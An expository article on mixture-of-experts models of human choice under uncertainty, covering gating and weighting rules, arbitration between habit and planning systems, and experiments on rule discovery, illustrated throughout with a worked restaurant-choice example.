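# Mixture-of-experts models of human decision-making under uncertainty

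## What it means to model a choice as a mixture

Mixture-of-experts models are mathematical models that treat a person's choice as the combined output of several predictors. Each predictor judges the options in its own way, and its influence varies with the circumstances. The idea began in machine learning in the late 1980s. Psychologists and neuroscientists now use it to explain how people choose when they are unsure which rule or strategy fits their situation. Rival models attribute each choice to one strategy, or to a single learning system with some randomness.

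### One dinner, two experts

Suppose Maria eats out every Friday at one of two restaurants, A and B, and has been to both many times. She also has a friend who cooks for a living and knows the local kitchens, and she usually hears where he has eaten that week. A mixture model would give her two *experts*. An expert is one predictor inside a larger model, and it need not be accurate. One expert predicts the quality of a meal from Maria's earlier visits. The other infers which restaurant is better from where her friend eats. This second expert is Maria's way of learning from her friend, not the friend himself.

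Each expert has a *weight*, its share of influence on the choice, and the weights sum to one. Suppose Maria would choose A with probability 0.9 if she relied only on her own visits, and with probability 0.4 if she relied only on the friend's habits. If her own visits have a weight of 0.6 and the friend's habits have a weight of 0.4, her probability of choosing A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

The *gate* is the part of the model that sets the weights. It may use the current situation (the friend's weight drops in the next town, where he knows nothing about the restaurants), the experts' past performance, or both. *Arbitration* is the process that determines how much control each expert gets, either by blending them or by choosing one.

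Experts learn from *prediction errors*, the differences between what they predicted and what happened. If Maria expects a meal worth 6 out of 10 at restaurant A and gets one worth 8, the error is +2. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* (Colas, O'Doherty and Grafton, 2024) starts from the standard model of learning from reward, in which the new estimate equals the old one plus a fixed fraction of the error. With a fraction of one quarter, Maria's estimate rises from 6 to 6.5. This running estimate is the *learned value* of going to A. The other expert makes a different kind of error, such as predicting that the friend will eat at B when he turns up at A.

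Values still have to become choices. *Softmax* is a formula that turns scores into probabilities, so that higher scores get larger shares. For two restaurants with learned values Q(A) and Q(B) it reads:

P(A) = exp(Q(A)/τ) / [exp(Q(A)/τ) + exp(Q(B)/τ)]

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. With values of 6.5 and 5.4 and a temperature of 0.5, Maria goes to A 90% of the time. With the same values and a temperature of 1.3, she goes there only 70% of the time. Many models also use this formula to turn scores for the experts into weights.

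Maria can also learn from her own experience in two different ways. *Model-free* learning stores one value per restaurant and adjusts it after each meal, without recording why the meals were good. *Model-based* learning represents what each choice leads to (this chef, that menu, a long wait on the terrace) and computes the value from that at the time of choice. If the chef at A moves to B, a model-based learner who hears the news can change restaurants the same evening, while a model-free learner needs several disappointing dinners first. But model-free learning takes little computation, whereas a model-based learner has to search through possible consequences. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, a comparative review, weighs this extra computation against the flexibility of model-based learning.

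### Where the architecture came from

When one neural network learns several subtasks, adjustments for one subtask disturb what it has learned about the others. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed using several small networks instead, plus another network, the gate, that learns which of them should handle each case.

Earlier systems of this kind had measured error in an unhelpful way. They compared the correct answer with the weighted blend of all the outputs. Suppose the correct answer is 6 and two equally weighted experts produce 2 and 10. The blend is exactly right and the error is zero, although each expert is off by 4. Training of this sort teaches experts to cancel each other's mistakes, and it tends to leave many of them active on every case. Jacobs and colleagues compared each expert with the correct answer separately, and only then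 took the weighted average of the squared errors:

error = Σ pᵢ (d − oᵢ)²

Here d is the correct answer, oᵢ the output of expert i and pᵢ its weight. In the example the error is now 16, and it falls only if an individual expert gets closer to 6 or the gate moves weight to a better one. The formula treats the gate as drawing one expert at random for each case, with the weights as probabilities, and only that expert answers. The gate raises an expert's weight for a case if the expert does better on it than the weighted average, and lowers it if the expert does worse.

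In a modest test, the networks had to distinguish four vowels using acoustic measurements from 75 speakers. Trained with a refined version of the new error measure, mixtures of four or eight very simple experts correctly classified 90% of the vowels of 25 unfamiliar speakers. Ordinary networks of similar size were equally accurate but needed between 2,200 and 2,450 passes through the training data, compared with about 1,100 for the mixtures. In every run, only two or three experts kept any substantial weight. The system also worked differently in training and in use, which matters for psychology. Training treated the experts as alternatives, only one of which produces the answer, but the finished system classified each vowel from a weighted average of all of them.

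*Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1994) arranges the gates in a tree, with experts at the tips, and blends the experts' outputs on the way up. The gates divide the possible inputs softly, so two experts count equally at the boundary between them and one dominates further away. Larger gate parameters make this change more abrupt, which lets one formula cover everything from a constant average to a sharp switch. The paper also separates an expert's prior weight, which depends only on the input, from its posterior weight, which also accounts for how well the expert predicted the outcome. For Maria, the prior weight is how far she would trust her friend in an unfamiliar part of town, and the posterior weight is how far she should have trusted him, given the meal.

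A mixture can get all of its flexibility from the gate. If each expert gives the same answer to every input, a fixed average of the experts is also a constant. But He, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, a later study prompted by the design's use in language models, that enough of these experts can approximate any continuous function when their softmax weights vary with the input.

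Neuroscientists adopted the architecture in the late 1990s, at first to interpret the brain's anatomy. The 2011 paper *Shifting responsibly* continues that work with a simulated agent that walks along a corridor of 14 positions. There is a reward at one end, and it changes ends every 2,500 steps. The agent has two modules, each with its own predictions and learned values, and a softmax rule favours the module that has recently predicted better. Each module came to specialise in one location of the reward. Late in training, the agent switched modules about 30 steps after the reward moved, whereas an agent restricted to one module had to relearn after each move. The 1990s proposal was to combine the modules' recommendations in a weighted sum, but for simplicity the 2011 model selects one module and follows its recommendation.

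Research on habit and planning was moving in the same direction. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, reviewed the evidence that model-free and model-based systems both control behaviour. In an early computational account, the system with the less uncertain value estimates controlled behaviour. Researchers could easily extend this idea to more than two systems.

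### The 2021 proposal

O'Doherty, Lee and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts* that the brain as a whole works as a mixture of experts. They made three claims.

The first claim is that control depends on relative reliability: the brain tracks how accurate each expert's predictions have been and gives more control to experts that are more reliable than the others. If the choices of Maria's friend become easier to interpret, Maria's own experience should lose influence, even if her memory of her own meals remains as good a guide as before. Evidence that a person's weights stay the same while the relative reliabilities change would count against this claim.

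The second claim is that when two experts predict equally well, the simpler one, which takes less thought, should get more control. Maria would then rely more on "A was good last time" than on a careful forecast of menus and chefs, until the forecast predicted better by enough to justify the extra thought.

The third claim is that one mechanism serves many domains. The same mechanism would arbitrate between Maria's habits and her planning, and between her own experience and her friend's. O'Doherty and colleagues are more careful about this claim, writing that results from individual and social learning "hint at the possibility" of a shared mechanism. Their caution is sensible because finding reliability-based control in two domains does not establish that a single controller is behind both. Two separate controllers could follow the same rule.

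Some evidence also favors widening the proposal. Colas and colleagues found that people in a reward-learning task tended to prefer the left or right button, and to repeat or (more often) alternate their recent presses, whatever the rewards. These biases were largest in poor learners, but good learners had them too. The paper calls them "nonexperts" because they influence the choice without predicting anything. If Maria sometimes ends up at A because she always turns left at her front door, a model with only two experts will wrongly attribute the visit to one of them.

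### Three things the word "mixture" can describe

"Mixture" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. It can mean that one person blends the experts in a single decision, so that both contribute to Maria's choice this Friday. It can mean that one person switches between experts over time, so that Maria follows her own experience in some weeks and her friend in others. Or it can mean that each person uses a single strategy but the strategies differ between people, so the mixture exists only in the sample.

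Psychologists who study category learning have names for the first two. Ashby (2026), in *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding*, distinguishes blending, in which every system contributes on every trial, from soft switching, in which control routinely passes back and forth between systems from trial to trial, and from hard switching, in which control changes once and permanently. Among prominent models of category learning, ATRIUM assumes blending, while COVIS and RULEX assume soft switching. Ashby concludes that people do switch, but much less often than existing models assume, though he calls the evidence meager.

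The average choice in an experiment usually cannot settle the matter. Suppose that diners in Maria's position choose A 70% of the time. Take the two experts from before, one favouring A with a probability of 90% and the other with a probability of 40%, and combine them in each of the three ways:

| Meaning of "mixture" | What happens | Share of choices for A | A on two Fridays running | One person's visits to A in 100 Fridays |
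|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | Everyone combines both experts every Friday, with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 70% | 49% | About 70 |
| Switching | Everyone follows one expert for a long stretch, then the other, spending 60% of Fridays on the first | 70% | About 55% | About 70 |
| Different people | 60% of diners always follow the first expert, 40% always follow the second | 70% | 55% | About 90 for some, about 40 for the rest |

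The third column is the same in every row. To tell the rows apart, an experimenter needs the order of the choices, which shows long stretches under one expert, and separate totals for each person, which show a divided population. But if Maria picks one expert afresh each Friday, with odds of 60 to 40, her choices follow exactly the same probabilities as a constant blend. No number of Fridays will distinguish the two, so the experimenter needs other evidence, such as a measurement of brain activity.

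Averages of this sort have misled psychologists before. According to a well-supported model of how young children add, they count up from the larger number, so the time they take grows with the smaller one. Siegler timed children and also asked them how they had solved each problem. Averaged over all trials, the times fitted the model as well as they had in earlier studies. But the model was wrong, because the children had used several different strategies.

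Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, found the same pattern in 493 people who could learn from their own rewards or from watching another player. Individual strategies varied, even though the group as a whole seemed to blend the two sources evenly, following the other player 49% of the time when the sources pointed to different choices. A model with fixed weights fitted 32% of participants best, and one with weights that shift with reliability fitted 27%. Another 24% were best described as using a single source, usually the other player. The remaining 17% showed no relevant learning.

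There may also be no mixture at all. A diner who relies only on her own visits, with the values and the temperature of 1.3 used earlier, also picks A 70% of the time. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) reports a subtler case, from a system that writes and tests psychological theories automatically. In a study of choices based on yes-or-no cues, two theories reached the final round. One was a mixture of two strategies, going by the single best cue and adding up all the cues by weight. The other, which won, was a single rule that adds up the cues after raising the validity of each (how often it points to the better option) to some power.

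The exponent determines how much the best cue counts relative to the others. If three cues have validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, an exponent of 1 means the two weaker cues together outweigh the best one, by 1.3 to 0.9. With an exponent of 10, the best cue counts for 0.35 and the other two together for about 0.03, so the best cue settles the choice almost alone. Two people with these exponents would appear to use different strategies, although both follow the same rule.

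## How the weights can be computed

In the dinner example, the weights were given as 0.6 for Maria's own visits and 0.4 for her friend's habits. A working model has to compute them from what she has experienced. Modellers have proposed several methods, which can produce different weights from the same evidence and sometimes even differ in which expert gets the larger weight.

### Bayes' rule

The textbook method treats each expert as a hypothesis about the world and sets its weight to the probability of that hypothesis, given the evidence so far. Every expert starts with a prior weight. After each outcome y, the model multiplies an expert's weight by the probability that the expert had assigned to that outcome, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one again:

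new wᵢ = wᵢ P(y | i) / Σⱼ wⱼ P(y | j)

Here P(y | i) is the probability that expert i gave to y, and the new weight is the expert's *posterior* weight. Averaging the experts' predictions with these weights is called *Bayesian model averaging*.

Suppose an optimistic expert puts the chance of a good meal at 0.8 and a pessimistic one puts it at 0.4. Each good meal doubles the odds in favour of the optimistic expert. Each bad meal, to which the experts gave probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, divides those odds by three. If both experts gave an outcome the same probability, it leaves the odds unchanged, however surprising it was.

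The method is hard to beat when one of the experts is right and conditions don't change, but it doesn't fit well with a person who keeps mixing the experts' predictions. As evidence accumulates, nearly all the weight goes to the single expert whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, even if no expert is right and a permanent blend would predict better. The weights are also slow to shift after a long record. After ten good meals in a row, the odds for the optimistic expert are 1,024 to 1, and if the chef then leaves, it takes seven bad meals in a row to put the doubtful expert ahead.

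### Selecting the more certain controller

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan compared two experts, a model-based planner and a model-free learner that uses stored values, by how uncertain each one's estimate was. They wanted to explain why some laboratory rats keep working for food they no longer want.

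In the usual experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever that releases a food pellet, and then to enter the food magazine to collect it. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. When the rat gets access to the lever again, pressing it delivers no food, so the rat cannot learn anything new from the result. Rats with moderate training now press much less, while those with extensive training keep pressing.

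In the theory, each controller holds a probability distribution for the value of each action, where the value is the probability that the action eventually leads to a wanted outcome. The mean of the distribution is the controller's best estimate, and the variance measures how unsure the controller is. For an action a in a situation s, the rule is:

Q(s, a) = the planner's mean, if the planner's variance is smaller; otherwise the stored mean

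A softmax over these winning values then produces the choice. So for any one action, a single controller supplies the value.

Planning is more certain early in training because it makes better use of scarce data. The planner learns a map (the lever leads to a pellet, the magazine leads to food), and each new experience immediately affects every value it computes from the map. Stored values improve more slowly, because the value of pressing the lever depends on the stored value of the next step, entering the magazine, which at first isn't based on experience either. The first pellet raises the value of entering the magazine, and some of that value passes back to the lever only on later trials. Daw and colleagues gave both controllers the same uncertainty at the start, and in every simulation the planner became more certain first.

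Both controllers gradually discount old observations because the world may change, so neither ever becomes perfectly certain. This limits the stored values more, so additional data alone would not make them more certain than the search. They can become more certain because Daw and colleagues assume that each step of a search adds some computational error, while looking up a stored value adds very little. Pressing the lever is one step further from the food than entering the magazine, so evaluating it takes an extra step of search. In the simulations, the stored value eventually became more certain than the search for the lever, but not for the magazine.

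When the food loses its value, the planner's estimate for the lever drops at once, because the map includes the food. The stored value stays high until the rat presses the lever and gets the food it no longer wants. So a moderately trained rat, which relies on the planner, stops pressing, while an extensively trained rat, which relies on the stored value, carries on. On this account habit is rational, because both controllers serve the same goal and the rat uses the one it can expect to be more accurate.

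The same mechanism accounts for two exceptions. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to a food's loss of value after long training. In the model, their experience is spread over more situations, so they never gather enough recent data on any one action for the stored value to take over. Entering the food magazine also remains sensitive, although the evidence was weaker because the effect reached significance only when the experimenters pooled several groups of rats.

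The theory reproduces the pattern of the results but not their exact sizes, and the late advantage of habit depends on the assumed search error. However, the theory makes a risky prediction about rats, which often have to taste the devalued food before they press less. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting makes the planner more certain and therefore more likely to control behavior, whereas the standard explanation is that the planner needs the tasting to learn the food's new value. If Daw and colleagues are right, animals without a working habit system should not need the tasting.

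Daw and colleagues mention averaging the two values, weighted by certainty, as an alternative to selecting the more certain one. Suppose that after the reward is devalued, the planner's value for the lever is 0 with a variance of 0.02, and the stored value is 0.9 with a variance of 0.01. Selection gives 0.9, while an average with weights proportional to 1/variance gives 0.6, so a rat that averages should press somewhat less than one that selects. Researchers would need separate records for each rat to distinguish averaging from a group in which some rats use the planner's value and others use the stored one.

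### Responsibility from recent squared errors

*Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Doya, Samejima and colleagues, 2002) describes a control system for tasks whose rules change. The system has several modules, each with a model that predicts what happens next and a controller that proposes actions. In one test, a simulated hunter chases prey on a 7-by-7 grid whose opposite edges join up. The prey moves in one of four diagonal directions, and the direction changes at random between trials. The module that best predicts the prey's next position gets the most weight, so its controller has the most influence on the hunter's move. Doya and colleagues call this weight the *responsibility signal*.

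The calculation starts from Bayes' rule and adds forgetting. Before each new outcome, the model raises the old weights to a power α between 0 and 1 and rescales them. With α at 0.8, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.85 and 0.15. An outcome from k steps ago therefore counts αᵏ as much as the latest one, which is about a tenth as much after ten steps when α is 0.8. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting it to 0 leaves only the latest outcome.

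When the experts predict a quantity, such as a speed, and their errors follow a normal distribution, the rule becomes a softmax over squared errors:

λᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ / 2σ²)

Here λᵢ is the responsibility of module i, and Eᵢ is the sum of its squared errors, with older errors discounted. Using this sum keeps the weights from jumping between modules at every step. The constant σ determines how strongly the rule favors modules with smaller sums. If two modules have sums that differ by 0.1, the one with the smaller sum gets a weight of 0.52 when σ² is 0.5 and 0.99 when σ² is 0.01.

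The responsibility signal also controls learning. A module with a responsibility of 0.9 takes nearly the full correction from each error, while a module with 0.1 barely changes. Modules can specialise because the one that predicts a situation well also learns most from it. The model can also start from a prior that depends on the setting, as when Maria gives her friend less weight in a town where he knows no restaurants.

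Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, adapted the rule to people who learn from reward. They kept a running average of each expert's squared reward prediction error δ and put it through a softmax:

Eᵢ ← γEᵢ + (1 − γ)δᵢ²

wᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/ν) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/ν)

The forgetting factor γ plays the same role as α, and the variance ν sets the sharpness of the weighting. Apart from the starting value, replacing the discounted sum with a running average changes only the scale. In the study's data, people who learned the task faster tended to have a smaller ν, so their weights shifted more decisively towards the better expert.

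### A running average of absolute errors

Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) point out in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* that habit saves effort only if the arbitrator needs little computation to select it. Tracking a full probability distribution for every value takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) proposed substitutes that need less, and tested them with brain scans.

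For the model-free learner, the substitute is a running average of the size of its reward prediction errors. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, who later used the same model, describe it as an estimator that learns to predict the next absolute error:

Ω ← Ω + η(|δ| − Ω)

reliability = (δmax − Ω) / δmax

Ω is the expected size of the error, η is a learning rate and δmax is the largest possible error. The reliability of an expert with no recent errors approaches 1. The rule resembles the Pearce–Hall theory, an older theory of animal learning in which recent surprises determine how much attention a cue gets. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* presents the rule in those terms.

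Lee and colleagues computed the planner's reliability differently. The planner's *state prediction error* is one minus the probability it gave to the situation that came next. The arbitrator makes a Bayesian estimate of reliability from the history of these errors, treating any error below a threshold as zero. In *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020) simplified this by using the running average of absolute errors for both systems. They call the result a proxy for true uncertainty.

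The reliabilities do not set the weights directly. They set the rates at which control flows from one system to the other:

dP/dt = α(1 − P) − βP

P is the weight of the planner, α is the rate of transition from habit to planning and β is the rate in the other direction. (This α has nothing to do with Doya's forgetting exponent.) The rate α falls as the habit learner becomes more reliable:

α(x) = A / (1 + exp(Bx))

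Here x is the reliability of the habit learner, A scales the rate, and B determines how steeply the rate falls as x increases. The rate β depends in a similar way on the planner's reliability. So the worse one system's predictions have been, the faster control shifts to the other.

Suppose α is 0.3 per trial, β is 0.1 and P starts at 0.5. On the next trial P rises by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.10, to 0.60, and on the trial after that by 0.06, to 0.66. It levels off at α/(α + β) = 0.75. With rates of 0.03 and 0.01, it would level off at the same value but take about ten times as long. Two people with the same current reliabilities can therefore have different weights if they started with different values of P. The arbitrator uses P to blend the values, Q = P × Q(planner) + (1 − P) × Q(habit), and a softmax turns the blend into a choice.

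This model also moves from planning to habit as training goes on. Geerts and colleagues simulated an agent on a track of five positions with a reward at the end 80% of the time. The agent had already explored the track at random, so the system that predicts future positions was reliable from the start. The reward learner was unreliable at first and gained influence as its errors shrank. In their simulation of rats in a maze, however, habit took over fully only because the model has a built-in preference for the system that needs less computation. Lee and colleagues included a similar bias towards habit when the reliabilities are equal, and their model accounts for the effort of planning in no other way. Daw's theory and Lee's therefore both need an assumption that favours habit to reproduce the late shift to it, which is search error in Daw's theory and a fixed bias in Lee's.

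### The same outcomes under three rules

A small example shows how the rules differ. A person presses a button that sometimes gives a reward. Two experts, A and B (not Maria's restaurants), make fixed predictions: A puts the probability of reward at 0.8 and B puts it at 0.4. Three presses produce a reward, a reward and no reward, in that order. Daw's rule can't be applied here because it requires a measure of how certain each expert is of its own prediction, which the example doesn't include.

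A gave the whole sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and B gave it 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. With equal priors, A's posterior weight is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.096) = 0.57.

For the absolute-error rule, a reward counts as 1 and no reward as 0. A's absolute errors are then 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and B's are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Both average errors start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.2. A's average after the first reward is 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.44. It ends at 0.474, and B's ends at 0.509. The largest possible error is 1, so the reliabilities are 0.526 and 0.491. If the weights are proportional to these reliabilities, leaving out the transition rates, A's weight is 0.526 / (0.526 + 0.491) = 0.52.

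The squared-error rule, in the form that Cortese and colleagues use, starts both averages at 0.25, with a forgetting factor of 0.8 and a variance of 0.1. A's squared errors are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.64, and B's are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16. After the first reward, A's average is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.208. The final averages are 0.2675 for A and 0.2637 for B. A's weight is therefore exp(−2.675) / [exp(−2.675) + exp(−2.637)] = 0.49, so B's is slightly larger.

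| | Start | After reward | After second reward | After no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight of A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Average absolute error of A, B | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.44, 0.52 | 0.39, 0.54 | 0.47, 0.51 |
| Absolute-error weight of A | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average squared error of A, B | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.21, 0.27 | 0.17, 0.29 | 0.27, 0.26 |
| Squared-error weight of A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

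The rules disagree because they differ in memory and in how heavily they penalise large errors. The posterior counts all three outcomes equally, whereas the running averages give the last outcome a share of 0.2, the second 0.16 and the first 0.128. The two rewards, which favour A, therefore have 1.44 times the influence of the final miss. A's absolute error is 0.4 smaller than B's on each reward and 0.4 larger on the miss, so A stays ahead under absolute error. A's squared error is only 0.32 smaller than B's on each reward but 0.48 larger on the miss. The loss is 1.5 times the gain, which slightly exceeds the factor of 1.44, so B overtakes A under squared error.

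If the miss had come first, the posterior would still be 0.57, but the absolute-error rule would give 0.54 and the squared-error rule 0.63. With Doya's form of forgetting added to the posterior, and α at 0.8, A's weight after the original sequence would drop to 0.47, so forgetting makes A lose the lead even under Bayes' rule.

The rules also differ in how close a weight can get to 1. Suppose reward comes 80% of the time, as A predicts. The posterior weight of A will approach 1. Under the ratio rule, the average absolute errors will settle around 0.32 for A and 0.56 for B, and A's weight will hover around 0.61 however long the person plays. Under the squared-error rule, A's weight will hover somewhere above 0.8. A researcher who finds that a person keeps blending therefore cannot tell from this alone whether the person is still unsure or is using a rule that blends indefinitely.

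### When to average and when to pick

Whether blending or selection works better depends largely on how the experts' errors are related. Suppose Maria wants to predict the quality of a meal. Forecasts from her own visits have a typical error of 2 points, those from her friend's habits have a typical error of 3, and neither tends to be too high or too low. If she picks the better expert, her mean squared error is 4. If the errors are independent, a plain average of the two forecasts lowers it to (4 + 9)/4 = 3.25, even though it includes the worse expert, because one expert's overestimate often offsets the other's underestimate. The best weights, 9/13 for her own visits and 4/13 for the friend's habits, reduce it to about 2.8.

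But if both experts always err in the same direction and in proportion, their errors don't cancel. The plain average then has a typical error of 2.5 points and a mean squared error of 6.25, and Maria should ignore her friend. With these numbers, a plain average is more accurate than her own visits alone only if the correlation between the errors is below 0.25.

Averaging also reduces the expected error for a person who does not know which expert is right. In the button example, the posterior after three outcomes is 4/7 for A and 3/7 for B. Someone who adopts A's figure of 0.8 will be off by 0.4 if B is right, and the expected squared error is 0.069. The weighted average of 0.63 is off in either case, but its expected squared error is only 0.039. Doya and colleagues give another reason for soft weights, which is that no module is good at anything early in training, and giving all the control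 to whichever is briefly ahead can lead to a poor division of the task.

Some decisions, however, do not allow a compromise. If one expert steers a cyclist to the left of a tree and another to the right, the average goes into the tree. Doya's system can make this mistake when actions are continuous, because it outputs a weighted sum of the proposed actions. When actions are discrete, it averages the action probabilities instead, so the cyclist goes left or right.

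Selection can also save effort, but only if the unselected expert stops computing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their version of Lee's model keeps computing planned values even when habit dominates. They suspect that in everyday life the planner eventually stops computing, because otherwise relying on habit would save no effort.

### Where reliability misleads

All these rules reward accurate predictions, but accuracy is an imperfect guide to which expert to follow, partly because some outcomes are random. If a restaurant serves a good meal exactly half the time, with no pattern, the best possible expert predicts 0.5 and is wrong by 0.5 every evening. Its reliability under the absolute-error rule never rises above 0.5, although it has nothing left to learn. When all the experts predict the same outcomes, this randomness affects them all, so the comparison stays roughly fair. In Lee's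 model they predict different outcomes, so the planner's reliability depends on surprising situations and the habit learner's on surprising rewards. A planner that has correctly learned that an action leads to two places with equal probability still has a state prediction error of 0.5 every time. Lee's model tolerates errors below a threshold, but the threshold would have to be very high to tolerate errors of this size.

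Absolute error even favours the wrong forecast. If reward comes 80% of the time, an expert that predicts 0.8 has an average absolute error of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An expert that always predicts certain reward has an average of only 0.2, and so looks more reliable. Squaring the errors corrects the ranking, because the average is then 0.16 for the first expert and 0.20 for the second.

Daw's theory contains the main fix, which is to measure ignorance separately from chance. A controller that has established that the probability of reward is exactly 50% still cannot predict the next outcome, but only because of chance. Suppose Maria starts out thinking that every frequency of good meals at a restaurant is equally likely. After 5 good meals out of 10, the variance of her estimate is about 0.019. After 500 out of 1,000 it is about 0.00025, while the average absolute error of her predictions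 is still 0.5. Tracking this variance takes the extra computation that Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid. A fix that takes less computation is to compare each error with the error that the expert should expect. An expert that predicts 0.5 should expect a squared error of 0.25, and only error above that would count against it.

A run of bad outcomes can have several causes. Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, distinguish uncertainty about which option is better now, about which kind of cue predicts reward, and about when the rewards will change. In their experiments with monkeys, the better option paid off only some of the time, the payoffs reversed without warning, and in one version the reward could depend on either the image or its position. A monkey that misses a reward may have been unlucky, may be following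 the wrong cue, or may be following the right cue with out-of-date values. Of these, only following the wrong cue is a good reason to move weight from one expert to another.

A different problem arises when experts share their mistakes. Suppose Maria adds a third expert, which learns from the local paper's restaurant column, and her friend writes that column. The new expert is exactly as accurate as the one that follows her friend. If all three experts are equally reliable, each gets a weight of one third, so the friend's opinion, including his errors, controls two thirds of the choice instead of half. Bayes' rule also counts his opinion twice if the experts start with equal priors. Maria can fix this by splitting one expert's prior between the two copies, if she knows who writes the column.

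If she does not know, she can learn the weights from the error of the combined forecast. *An Investigation of Vehicle Behavior Prediction Using a Vector Power Representation* uses this method to combine several models that forecast where a vehicle will be:

change in wᵢ = κ × vᵢ × (observed position − blended forecast)

Here vᵢ is the forecast of model i and κ is a learning rate. All the weights respond to the same error, that of the blended forecast. Learning stops once the blend is right, so adding a copy of a model does not increase the total influence of its forecast. In Maria's case, the friend and the column would end up sharing the influence that the friend alone would have had. Jacobs and colleagues avoided using the error of the blend because training on it led their networks to cancel each other's mistakes. That risk is smaller here because the forecasting models are fixed and only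 their weights change. However, the weights no longer have to sum to one, so they can't be read simply as shares of control.

Experts may also overlap only in part. A gate can allow for this if it tracks how their errors vary together. If Maria's typical error is 2 points and the friend's is 3, the best weight for the friend is 0.31 when their errors are unrelated, 0.14 when the correlation is 0.5, and zero when it is two thirds. However, the gate must then track every pair of experts, and ten experts make 45 pairs.

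Finally, an accurate expert may be useless for making a choice. Suppose the meals at two restaurants are really worth 7 and 5 points. One expert predicts 9 and 7, which is wrong by 2 points each time but always ranks the better restaurant higher. Another predicts 6 for both, which is wrong by only 1 point each time but cannot help Maria choose. Every rule based on the size of errors gives the second expert more weight. Doya's responsibility signal has a related limitation, because it depends only on how well each module predicts the next situation. If the reward changes but the surroundings behave as before, the weights don't change in response.

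One fix takes the size of the reward into account. In the model of Charpentier and colleagues, the reliability of a person's own experience is the last reward (as a fraction of 100 points) minus the scaled size of the last prediction error. If the other source, watching another player, has a reliability of 0.5 and neither source has a built-in advantage, a person's own experience gets a weight of 0.38 after a perfectly predicted reward of 0 and 0.62 after a perfectly predicted reward of 100. An expert that accurately predicts low rewards therefore no longer gets much weight. But the formula also increases an expert's weight when rewards are high regardless of which expert is followed.

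Woo and colleagues compared four measures of an expert's reliability: the size of the reward prediction error, the value of the chosen option, the sum of the two options' values, and the difference between those values. By the last measure, the expert that predicts 9 and 7 scores 2 and the expert that predicts 6 for both scores 0, so the first is correctly ranked as more reliable. But an expert can also score well by predicting a large difference in the wrong direction. The most direct way to fix this is to judge experts by the results of their advice. The neuroscientists Frank and Badre use such a rule, crediting an expert when the choice it favoured brings a reward.

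## Experiments in which people search for a hidden rule

Someone who looks for a rule by trial and error may have several candidates in mind, and may either blend them in each response or act on only one at a time. Experiments with hidden rules can help distinguish these possibilities because the experimenter knows which rules could be right and when the right one changes.

### Eighteen pictures and three buttons

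Badre, Kayser and D'Esposito (2010), in *Frontal Cortex and the Discovery of Abstract Action Rules*, asked 20 people to learn which of three buttons to press for each of 18 pictures. Each picture showed one of three shapes, at one of three orientations, in a box of one of two colours. A sound after each press indicated whether it was right. Each person learned two such sets of 18, with 360 trials per set, so each picture came up about 20 times.

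In the *flat* set, no pattern connected the pictures with the buttons, so people had to learn 18 separate answers. In the *hierarchical* set, only the shape mattered inside a red box, and only the orientation mattered inside a blue box. Someone who discovered this rule had just eight things to learn: a button for each shape, a button for each orientation, and which feature to use with each colour. The instructions were the same for both sets and did not mention the rule.

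Simple hypotheses are tempting in the hierarchical set because they are partly right. A person who uses shape alone can get all nine red pictures right and, by chance, three of the nine blue ones, for an accuracy of 67%. By the end of training, people were right 84% of the time in the hierarchical set and 58% of the time in the flat set, where guessing gives 33%. Their accuracy tended to jump in the hierarchical set but rose gradually in the flat set. The benefit was limited to the pictures covered by a discovered rule. People who mastered all nine pictures of one colour had learned those pictures sooner than the others in the same set.

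A jump in accuracy may occur because a person has dropped one rule and adopted another, or because they are using a mixture of experts, whose softmax weights can change quickly once one expert outperforms the others. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a model that predicts each person's choices trial by trial.

### A model with ten experts

Frank and Badre (2012), in *Mechanisms of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Corticostriatal Circuits 1*, built such a model for this task. Seven of its experts are flat: one for each feature, one for each pair of features, and one for the complete picture. Each expert estimates how often each button brings a reward, given the features it covers. The shape expert pools the six pictures that share a shape, so it learns fast but cannot exceed 67% accuracy in the hierarchical set. The complete-picture expert can eventually get everything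 right, but it has to learn each picture separately.

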